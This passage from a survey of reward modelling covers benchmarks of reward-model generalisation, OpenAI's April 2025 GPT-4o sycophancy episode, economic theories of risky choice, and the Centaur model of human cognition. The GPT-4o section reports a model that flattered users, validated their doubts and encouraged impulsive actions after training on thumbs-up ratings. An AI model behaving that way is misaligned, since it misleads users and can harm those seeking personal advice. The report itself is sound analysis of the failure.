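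*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can adapt when the request reveals what the user wants. Zhou and Li took 1,097 prompts and had language models write four answers to each, which differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. For each answer, they wrote a version of the prompt that only this answer fits. One version of a prompt about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. For each version, the reward model has to score the fitting answer highest.

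The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer from four 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best result on pairs was 69.97%, which would have looked acceptable in an ordinary benchmark. Choosing among four answers is closer to what happens in training, which in effect searches far more than four answers and can push the assistant toward a single overrated one.

| Reward model | Fitting answer chosen from two | Fitting answer chosen from four | Same ranking for three phrasings |
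|---|---|---|---|
| Best scalar model (8 billion parameters) | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Large language model ranking all four (235 billion parameters) | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |

The large language model matched the much smaller scalar model in accuracy but was far less stable. It gave the same full ranking for all three phrasings of a request only 16% of the time. A training signal this sensitive to wording would reward different behaviour for users who want the same thing.

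Language models wrote both the requests and the answers in RMGAP, and Zhou and Li inspected only a fifth of the examples by hand, so real users' requests might give different figures. They also did not train assistants against the 24 reward models to see whether the highest-ranked produce better assistants. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that a reward model's accuracy on comparisons may not match its performance in training. Still, a reward model that misses the preferences revealed in RMGAP's prompts is unlikely to do better with users who don't reveal theirs.

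### Specialist and generalist reward models

One response to domain shift is to train a reward model on many kinds of task at once, but the tasks can interfere with each other. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained generative reward models, which write a critique before they choose between two answers. The table shows one model's accuracy on a standard benchmark as the researchers added domains to the training data.

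| Domains in training | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Training on mathematics helped with code but harmed safety, and each added domain then took something from mathematics. The cause lies in the parameters that the domains share. If $g_m$ and $g_s$ are the gradients of the losses for mathematics and safety, $\lambda_m$ and $\lambda_s$ the weights of the two domains, and $\eta$ the step size, one step of joint training changes the mathematics loss by approximately

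$$\Delta L_m \approx -\eta\,\big(\lambda_m \|g_m\|^2 + \lambda_s\, g_m \cdot g_s\big)$$

The first term always lowers the loss. The second raises it when the two gradients conflict, and if the increase is larger than the decrease from the first term, the step makes the model worse at mathematics. The gradients could plausibly conflict because judging a proof means checking each step, while judging safety means considering what the user intends to do with the answer.

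Su and colleagues avoid some of this interference by training a separate specialist for each domain and then combining them in one student model. The student writes its own critiques, and the specialist for that domain shows, for each word, whether it would have made that word more or less probable. The researchers also rebalance the domains, because critiques of mathematics are so long that they supplied 63% of the text. Without rebalancing, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety.

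Combining the specialists into one student preserved their accuracy in their own domains but added little on tasks that none of them had been trained on. Averaged over four tests per domain, the student nearly equalled the specialists on mathematics (86.0% against 86.9%) and code (73.9% against 74.1%), and beat them on safety (78.6% against 76.4%). Outside the three domains, the results were mixed. On a chat benchmark, the student scored 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for the same base model without any of this training and 58.1% for a model trained jointly on all three domains. The student was better than the jointly trained model at picking the best of several pieces of creative writing, but worse at comparing two of them. With a different base model, the student scored slightly lower than the jointly trained model on one code test.

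In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried to make a reward model generalize more broadly by first training it without preference labels. The model learned to write two different responses to each of 400,000 prompts, which taught it what responses look like. It then learned from labelled comparisons to pick the better response. The researchers treated each label as 90% certain, which discourages the model from predicting any preference with near-certainty.

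| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | Test from the training domain | Test from outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3% | 74.1% |
| Scalar with an added language-writing objective | 72.7% | 77.4% |
| Generative, without the first stage | 66.8% | 80.0% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% |

The two tests differ in difficulty, so scores can be compared only within a column. The plain scalar model beat the plain generative one inside the training domain but lost to it outside. A developer who chose between them by held-out accuracy would have picked the one that generalised worse. GRAM scored 2.3 points lower than the best scalar model inside the domain and 7.7 points higher outside. With a smaller base model, GRAM led on both tests.

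The researchers also tested for overoptimisation by using each reward model to choose the best of up to 244 answers. Another reward model, fitted to preferences matched to the test prompts, scored the chosen answers. With the ordinary reward models, quality began to fall once the divergence passed 3. GRAM largely avoided this decline over the range tested, but the scoring model may share some of GRAM's errors because it is also a reward model.

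GRAM's broad first stage of training reduced the number of new labels it needed but did not eliminate the need for them. With 3,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, it reached 75.6% on the summary task, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on all 92,000. The first stage helped more when it included more summaries. In a separate test with 5,000 labels, a model without the first stage reached 56.5%. A first stage with no summaries raised this to 67.4%, one with some summaries to 71.6%, and one with only summaries to 74.7%.

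### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. A narrow signal of approval had made the updated model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

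OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not give the weights, but an invented example shows how changing them can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 1.5 points higher on user feedback. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight and user feedback has 30%, the agreeable answer scores 0.25 points lower overall. If each has 50%, it scores 0.25 points higher, and training makes agreeable answers more common.

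The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it shared a weakness with the new training signal, in that both favour an assistant that learns to please people in the moment.

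OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and the company saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse. So it is unclear from this episode how much harm the approval signal would have done by itself.

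The episode does show a limit of fresh human labels. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from real users reacting to ChatGPT's own answers, which is the data a developer would want if worried about new outputs or new people. More of these ratings would have corrected a reward model that mispredicted users' reactions, but here the reactions themselves were a poor guide to quality. An ensemble trained on the same ratings would have had the same fault. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Liang and colleagues found the same problem in their shopping experiment.

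The same signal can also mean different things in different tasks. A thumbs-up for working code is fairly good evidence that the code was useful, but a thumbs-up for personal advice may only mean that the user liked being told they were right. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its work.

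OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to its expert testers. It also planned a trial phase that interested users could join. Those volunteers may differ from most of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI conceded that no single default personality could suit all of its users.

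## Psychological theories and flexible predictors when the domain changes

Most reward models are flexible networks that learn nearly everything from their data, and they often lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. A developer could instead start from a psychological theory, a formula that covers every choice of a certain kind and has a few adjustable numbers. The theory can't fit every detail of the data, but it makes a definite prediction about choices nobody has observed. Researchers have compared the two approaches most closely on gambles, where the theories are precise and experiments are cheap.

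### Two theories of risky choice

Expected utility theory describes a person who gives each prize a value, multiplies it by the prize's probability and adds up the results. Suppose a lottery pays $z_1$ with probability $p$ and $z_2$ otherwise. The certainty equivalent $y$ is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the lottery, and it satisfies

$$u(y) = p\,u(z_1) + (1-p)\,u(z_2)$$

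A common utility function for gains is $u(z) = z^{1-\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures dislike of risk. A person with $\eta = 0$ values a 50% chance of 10 dollars at 5 dollars, and one with $\eta = 0.42$ values it at about 3 dollars.

Cumulative prospect theory is a later version of the prospect theory behind *KTO*. It values gains as $z^a$ and losses as $-(-z)^b$, and replaces the probability $p$ with a weight:

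$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

With $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a person treats a 1% chance as 9% and a 99% chance as 91%. If $a = 1$, this person would pay about 9 dollars for a 1% chance of winning 100 dollars. The four parameters $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ determine every prediction.

### From one group of people to another

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, compared both theories with two flexible methods. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions about prizes and probabilities to sort lotteries into groups, and predicts the average answer in each group. The other was kernel regression, which predicts mainly from people's answers to similar lotteries. The data were certainty equivalents from 44 subject pools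 (groups of participants) in 14 published papers. One paper supplied 30 of the pools, each from a different country.

Within each pool, the researchers first trained each method on nine tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest. Both flexible methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, but not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

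They then fitted each method to one pool and used it to predict another. The transfer error is the typical size of the resulting mistakes, measured in dollars as a root-mean-square. Some pools are hard for any method to predict, because participants give different answers to the same lottery. The normalised transfer error corrects for this:

$$\frac{e(\rho(S_{\text{train}}),\, S_{\text{target}})}{\min_{\hat\rho}\, e(\hat\rho(S_{\text{target}}),\, S_{\text{target}})}$$

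Here $\rho(S)$ is a method fitted to pool $S$, and $e$ is its error on the target pool. The denominator is the smallest error any of the compared methods reaches when fitted directly to the target. A value of 1 means that the method trained elsewhere matches this smallest error, and a value of 2 means that its error is twice as large.

| Method | Error within a pool (random forest = 1) | Transfer error in dollars | Normalised transfer error |
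|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.06 | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1 | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | About 1 | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 |

The ranges in the last two columns are 81% forecast intervals. Andrews and colleagues computed the error for all 1,892 ordered pairs of pools and took the 5th and 95th percentiles. Each range covers 90% of the observed errors, but it is guaranteed to contain the error on a new pool only 81% of the time, because the 44 pools are a sample. The guarantee assumes that the new pool comes from the same population as the other 44.

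All four methods transferred almost perfectly in their best cases, but the flexible methods did far worse in the bad ones. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, but rarely by much, while its error was sometimes many times prospect theory's, and in one case 32.8 times. Expected utility was the least accurate method within pools, but across them its normalised error had the lowest upper limit. A developer who can check a human model in the new domain before using it might still prefer the forest, but one who can't has good reason to prefer a theory.

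Data from the target pool would also help the random forest most. One measure divides each method's transfer error by its error when fitted to the target. The upper end of the interval for this ratio was 1.30 for expected utility, 1.82 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest. Training on three pools instead of one narrowed the forest's interval considerably, but the theories kept their advantage.

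### New people and new lotteries

Andrews and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the flexible methods learned quirks of one group that other groups don't share, on the 30 pools from different countries. Participants in 29 of the pools had answered the same 27 lotteries, and those in the other had answered 23 of them. Across these pools, the intervals for transfer error were practically identical for all methods.

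The gap disappeared because the lotteries stayed the same, so no method had to extrapolate to new ones. People in Japan and Peru may value the same lottery differently, but a method fitted to one country, whether a theory or a random forest, can do little better than repeat that country's answers for the other. When the lotteries change as well, a method has to predict how people would answer questions that were not in the data it was fitted to.

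In a small example from the paper, expected utility and a decision tree are each fitted to one observation, that people value a 50% chance of 10 dollars at 3 dollars. If people elsewhere value the same lottery at 4 dollars, both methods are wrong by 1 dollar. Now suppose a new lottery pays 20 dollars with a probability of 10% and 10 dollars otherwise, and people value it at 11 dollars. Expected utility predicts just under 11 dollars, but the tree still predicts 3, which is less than the smallest prize.

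Andrews and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to forecast how much worse the forest would do than prospect theory. Using only the lotteries each pool had faced, and none of the answers, they cut the squared error of this forecast by 70%. In three pools, the prizes were the same in every lottery and only the probabilities varied, so a forest trained on one of them could not learn that people pay more for lotteries with larger prizes. After training on one of these pools, the forest's error averaged 5.47 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.43 times after training on any other pool.

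Statisticians call it covariate shift when the questions change, and model shift when people's answers to the same questions change. An assistant whose outputs change during training causes covariate shift, and a good theory of human judgement would help a reward model most in this case. Serving users with different tastes is a model shift, and a theory fitted to the old users would have no special advantage. But nobody has a formula for what makes a medical answer or an essay good that is comparable to what economists have for lotteries. Lotteries are easier to model because three numbers describe one completely, and economists have long known roughly how people respond to each number.

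There is little evidence outside gambling. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, cites a 2019 result in which economic models were better than flexible methods for advising on cash-transfer programmes in new settings. The review concludes that researchers still need to establish how broadly this advantage applies.

Flexible predictors can also apply some of what they learn from one kind of decision to another when the person stays the same. In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026), a predictor forecast people's choices in one economic domain from their choices in others. Its average error was 0.227 on a normalised scale, against 0.273 for always guessing the median of the training sample. But little of this transfer remained when the predictor had no labelled examples from the new domain.

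### What a much larger dataset adds

Each pool in the study by Andrews and colleagues faced between 1 and 66 different lotteries. A flexible method trained on thousands of lotteries has to extrapolate less. In 2019, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues released a dataset with more than 240,000 human judgements on over 13,000 problems.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used these problems in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. According to *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a neural network with no theory built in outperformed every existing psychological theory once it was trained on the whole dataset. The researchers then used networks constrained to the form of a theory to find out what the existing theories had missed. They found that how people treat prizes and probabilities depends on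 the pair of gambles in front of them, rather than following one fixed rule.

This is compatible with the results of Andrews and colleagues. The network's test problems came from the same collection as its training problems, so they were within its domain, where flexible methods had also predicted best in the smaller study. Accuracy on thousands of problems from one experiment doesn't show how well a model will predict participants who were recruited and paid differently.

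Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) examined that question in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*. They compared models trained on the large online dataset with models trained on laboratory data, and found evidence of a bias specific to the online data. When one gamble was clearly better than the other, the online participants' choices were closer to an even split than the laboratory participants' choices. The researchers suspected that the difference came from noisier decisions. When they added decision noise to a network trained on the laboratory data, it predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not been trained on them.

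Noise in choice data can look like psychology. Suppose that 95% of attentive people pick the better of two gambles, but one in five online participants clicks at random. Then 86% of online participants will pick the better gamble. A network trained on their choices will predict that 14% of people pick the worse one, even when the people are attentive and the true figure is 5%. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers corrects for this if the developer can estimate how common such answers are. A flexible network doesn't separate noise from psychology by itself, because modelling both helps it predict its training data.

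Because of the dataset bias, part of a network's lead over a theory may come from predicting one experiment's participants, and that part will not transfer. The 2021 findings still have value, since noise that pushes choices towards an even split can't easily explain every way in which the alternatives affect how people treat prizes.

### Building a theory into a flexible model

Hybrid models are designed to keep a theory's predictions about unfamiliar cases while using data to correct them. One way to do this is to give the learning algorithm quantities that are important in the theory. Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016) did this in *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning*, using problems from a 2015 competition to predict choices between gambles. Their fairly simple algorithm reproduced all 14 classic biases that the competition covered and beat every other machine-learning entry.

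Another way is to train a network on the theory's predictions before training it on human data. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues used existing theories to generate artificial choices, trained networks to predict them, and then continued training on a small set of real decisions. The artificial choices are free and have no noise. The network's predictions start out close to the theory's, and training on human data changes them where people behave differently. The resulting models outperformed previous ones on two standard benchmarks.

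The method addresses a shortage of data, since ordinary networks need very large samples to find a pattern in noisy human choices. It should also help with new gambles, because the artificial choices can include gambles that no participant has faced. But the network may not keep the theory's predictions for those gambles, because further training on a narrow set of human choices can change its predictions for all gambles.

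### Equations as the reward for a simulated person

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds psychological theory into the training signal for language models meant to simulate people who change their minds in different ways. The simulations are criminal trials based on cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A prosecutor presents evidence over three rounds, and a simulated court estimates how likely the defendant is to be guilty.

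Each simulated court follows an equation. In Grether's rule, named after an economist, the belief in guilt moves from $\mu_0$ to $\mu$ according to

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = L^{\beta}\left(\frac{\mu_0}{1-\mu_0}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard of correct reasoning. Starting from 50%, evidence with $L = 4$ should raise the belief to 80%. A court that overreacts, with $\beta = 2$, goes to 94%, and one that underreacts, with $\beta = 0.5$, stops at 67%.

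Another rule, affine distortion, moves the belief only part of the way from the starting point to the Bayesian answer. Halfway would be 65% in the example. Motivated updating is similar, but how far the belief moves depends on the evidence, so the court resists some evidence more than other evidence.

Large language models could follow such rules roughly when the prompt described them, but small ones could not do so reliably. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained three small models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, by reinforcement learning. The reward was

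$$r = 1 - |\mu_{\text{model}} - \mu^*|$$

where $\mu^*$ is the belief that the equation prescribes. If the rule gives 65% and the model answers 80%, the reward is 0.85. Computing $\mu^*$ requires a strength for each piece of evidence, which another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied. Thirty-five online workers reviewed these ratings and changed about half of them, and the original and adjusted ratings had a correlation of roughly 0.6.

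The researchers trained the models on Grether's rule alone, then tested them on unseen types of decision-maker by asking them to follow other rules. The table shows the average distance from the correct belief before and after training, so lower is better.

| Rule in the test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.372 → 0.192 | 0.313 → 0.216 | 0.301 → 0.075 |
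| Affine distortion | 0.235 → 0.225 | 0.264 → 0.268 | 0.284 → 0.207 |
| Motivated updating | 0.190 → 0.260 | 0.203 → 0.262 | 0.184 → 0.267 |

Learning one theory of belief did not teach the three models to follow theories in general. Training made all of them worse on motivated updating, the theory that least resembles Grether's rule. They did improve on Bayes' rule, but Bayes' rule is Grether's rule with both parameters at 1, which is in the middle of the training range.

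Training on a mixture of rules gave better results. It reduced the error by an average of 26.5% on tests that Cheng and colleagues describe as having out-of-distribution parameters, but by the ranges they report, only about a third of these test cases fell outside the parameters used in training. The error also fell for all three models on three rules that were not in the mixture. The researchers note that those rules have a structure similar to Bayes' rule. One of them is even closer to the training data, because with the test's starting belief of 50%, it prescribes exactly the same beliefs as Grether's rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.7$.

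Cheng and colleagues also compared simulated courts with real verdicts. They fitted Grether's rule to each of 446 court sessions, picked ten sessions at random, and prompted language models with either the fitted equation or a verbal description of the court's character. GPT-5.4 matched 78.2% of the verdicts with the equation and 73.6% with the description. Claude Sonnet 4 matched 80.2% with the equation and 71.1% with the description. The two Llama models did slightly worse with the equation. This is weak evidence about prediction, because they had fitted the equation to verdicts from the same sessions, and the descriptions conveyed only whether each parameter was above or below 1. Juries decided these cases too, so the parameters summarise a courtroom rather than one person's reasoning.

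The researchers also used the simulated courts to train the same three small models as prosecutors, rewarding them for raising the court's belief in guilt. When tested on a mixture of courts, prosecutors trained against a mixture moved beliefs 2.5% to 12% further than those trained only against Bayesian courts. When tested on courts with parameters fitted to the historical sessions, two of the three models gained much more from training against a mixture, but the third, Mistral, did slightly worse. GPT-5-mini played the court in training, so these figures measure success against a simulation, not against people.

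An equation gives an exact training signal that is easy to compute, because a program can check every answer against it, but the check measures only agreement with the theory. If real jurors reason in a way that none of the equations describes, a model can get full reward and still simulate them badly. The exact calculation also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, and they rarely are in a real trial, where one witness often repeats or depends on another. A developer who doesn't trust any of the available equations can instead train the simulator on recorded human choices, as the language model Centaur was trained on data from psychology experiments.

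## General models of human cognition trained on behavioural data

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) collected data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each participant's whole session as text, starting with the instructions and then recording, for each trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. The collection, called Psych-101, includes gambles, memory tests, planning and categorisation tasks, and bandit games, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts.

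The researchers built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and trained adapters, a small set of added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number. Only the participants' responses counted towards the training loss, so Centaur learned to predict behaviour rather than the wording of the instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

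The theories of lottery choice in the previous section apply to one kind of decision. Centaur gives a prediction for any experiment someone can describe in words, and it predicts people's mistakes and habits as well as their preferences, so it is closer to a general human model than those theories are.

### Tests on new people, tasks and domains

Binz and colleagues measured accuracy by the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the same loss that developers use to fit a reward model, averaged over all responses:

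$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice on trial $t$. The NLL is measured in nats, and lower is better. Random guessing scores 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three. Taking $e^{-\text{NLL}}$ converts the score back to a typical probability, so an NLL of 0.44 means the model typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64%.

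For the main test, the researchers trained the model on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and used it to predict the behaviour of the rest. They then tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
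| Bandit game with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the psychological models did in all but one experiment. It typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a participant made, compared with 57% for the psychological models.

The new cover story was for the two-step task, in which a player chooses a spaceship, travels to a planet and looks for treasure there. Psychologists use the task to distinguish people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever paid off last time. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The bandit game changed a task's structure only modestly, since Psych-101 already contained bandit games with two options and with more than three. Logical reasoning was a new domain, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training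 data. They also tested six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. Centaur had a lower NLL than Llama in all six, although the difference was not statistically significant in one, a long chain of decisions.

The psychological models were at some disadvantage in these comparisons. Each had a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. For the three-option game, the researchers took the parameters from a two-option game, and the resulting model did little better than guessing. These choices don't affect Centaur's lead over Llama. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain that lead either, because versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions or to reason predicted people's behaviour no better than the original.

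### Predictions that survive without the task

A model can predict someone's next choice fairly well without knowing anything about the task. Suppose a person repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A model that has learned only this habit has an NLL of

$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 0.50$$

which is well below the 0.69 of guessing. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns of this kind. They found that it beat psychological models even when the prompt described no task, and that it did worse than them on other tasks when they removed the record of earlier choices.

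Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. In one version they deleted the instructions and kept the record of each trial. In another they deleted everything except the sequence of keys the participant pressed. In the third they replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J, regardless of the rest of the text.

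With the instructions removed or replaced by false ones, Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four tasks. With only the sequence of keys, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They also found that the original prompts gave significantly better predictions than any altered version, so the deleted text had helped somewhat.

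The instruction to output J is a weaker test than it looks, because the rest of the prompt showed a real participant pressing other keys too. A good predictor of that participant should give more weight to this record than to an instruction the participant evidently never followed. The result is more troubling for a developer who wants to know how people would behave under new instructions, since a model that ignored those instructions would have no record of behaviour to correct its predictions.

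Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* notes that Liu and Ding did not address Centaur's accuracy on participants left out of its training. However, that accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut, because new participants also tend to repeat their choices.

Binz and colleagues had themselves found signs that Centaur relies heavily on the record of a person's earlier choices. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and more money later, Centaur only matched the psychological models when it predicted each response without seeing the others. Using the record is partly legitimate psychology, because someone who has taken several risks is probably more willing than average to take another. But a developer who wants to predict an unknown user's verdict on a single answer has no such record to supply.

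### Simulating people instead of predicting them

When Centaur predicts a participant's next choice, the transcript contains that person's real earlier choices, so a wrong prediction on one trial doesn't affect the next. A simulator has to continue from its own choices, so a strange choice stays in the transcript and influences later ones.

Binz and colleagues ran Centaur this way on three tasks and found it similar to people. In the horizon task, a bandit game, it earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for human players, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did. In the two-step task, some simulated players planned ahead, some repeated what had worked and some mixed the two, as people do. In the third task, players predicted the behaviour of either people or an artificial agent. Centaur was right 64% of the time about people and 35% about the agent, which human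 players had also found harder to predict.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur reproduces the patterns that such tasks are designed to reveal, and often it did not. In their first test, one slot machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after 50 trials. A model that merely repeats the previous choice predicts a player well on almost every trial except the one where the player switches machines, but it tends to stay with the losing machine when it plays by itself. Centaur predicted the players' choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted to the swap only weakly, and in some runs not at all, while Llama behaved more like the players. The players were simulated with a standard learning equation, so this test is clearer evidence of a gap between predicting and simulating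 than of a difference between Centaur and real people.

The other two tests used human data. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur's simulated players didn't show this effect, even though the task was in its training data. Binz and colleagues had compared the players' rewards and an overall measure of exploration. Both can look right even when the trial-by-trial pattern is wrong. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where players must infer a hidden rule and notice when it changes, Centaur made many more errors than people. Centaur had not been trained on this test, and a psychological model designed for the test was better at both prediction and simulation.

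Developers can use a model that only predicts behaviour to score an answer, but a low negative log-likelihood (NLL) doesn't guarantee that the model can simulate a user in a long conversation. NLL measures how well the model predicts one step at a time, given a real person's history.

### Prediction without a theory

The commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it. It also argues that nothing in Centaur imposes the basic limits of the human mind, so simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions can make it behave in ways no person would.

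In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur would be expected to agree with human responses whether or not it works as a mind does, because training rewarded that agreement. They gave other language models a description of the two-step task, without training them on human choices. These models fitted the behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Untuned models could also match human brain activity closely, which weakens another argument for Centaur, that training made its internal activity more like the brain's.

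Accurate prediction would be enough for a training signal if the developer knew the model would stay accurate on new material. A theory provides some reason to expect this, as the lottery experiments showed, but the only evidence for a network is its record on past tests. Centaur also doesn't solve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. It can predict that people will choose the worse of two options, but not whether they wanted that option or made a mistake.

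Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to improve theories instead of replacing them, and they tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, proposed a rule from the data: people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule that combines the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability fitted the data as well as Centaur. On a measure where lower is better, the revised rule scored 71.7, Centaur 72.5 and the original rule 181.7. The revised rule is a short formula that a developer can inspect, but finding it took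 a separate investigation of one experiment.

### Which parts of the prompt the models use

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested the shortcut argument on many more tasks. They trained fourteen smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. They divided the information in each prompt into four kinds: the instructions, the stimuli (what the participant has been shown, up to and including the current trial), the feedback on past trials, and the participant's earlier choices. In its strongest form, the shortcut argument implies that the earlier choices alone should be enough to predict the next one.

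Earlier studies had deleted whole blocks of text. Oh and Gobet added a condition that keeps the sentences but hides what they convey, so that "a big black square" becomes "a shape" and a specific number of points becomes "some points". They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing was left:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

where $k$ is the number of options. With two options, a model that scores 0.45 on the full prompt and 0.49 without the instructions has kept 0.84 of its advantage. The table gives averages for eight of the models over 27 experiments.

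| Prompt | Advantage retained |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and feedback masked, minimal instructions | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices only, minimal instructions | −0.26 |

The small loss from removing the instructions agrees with Liu and Ding's finding. But masking the stimuli and feedback made the models worse than guessing. According to Oh and Gobet, this step destroyed 75.7% of the learned information, which is its share of the total fall from 1.00 to −0.26. Removing the instructions accounts for 12.5% of that fall, and removing the remaining sentence structure accounts for 11.7%.

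Xie and Zhu's result on choice history also held for the two sequential tasks they had examined, but not for the average experiment. The disagreement is therefore largely about which tasks to test. The models use past choices in tasks where one choice predicts the next, and in other tasks they depend on what the participant saw and was told.

A second experiment supports this reading. Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials 50 times for each prediction. Shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, because the trials are independent. It did change them in a task where people choose between money now and money later, and each offer depends on the previous answer.

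The masking result has two limits. Oh and Gobet masked prompts only for their own models, not for Centaur, which is at least five times larger. Also, a score below guessing means the models made confident wrong predictions, perhaps partly because they had never seen prompts full of phrases like "some points". The experiment shows that these models rely on stimuli and feedback, but it doesn't measure how well a model trained on choice histories alone could do.

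### Why size matters only on new experiments

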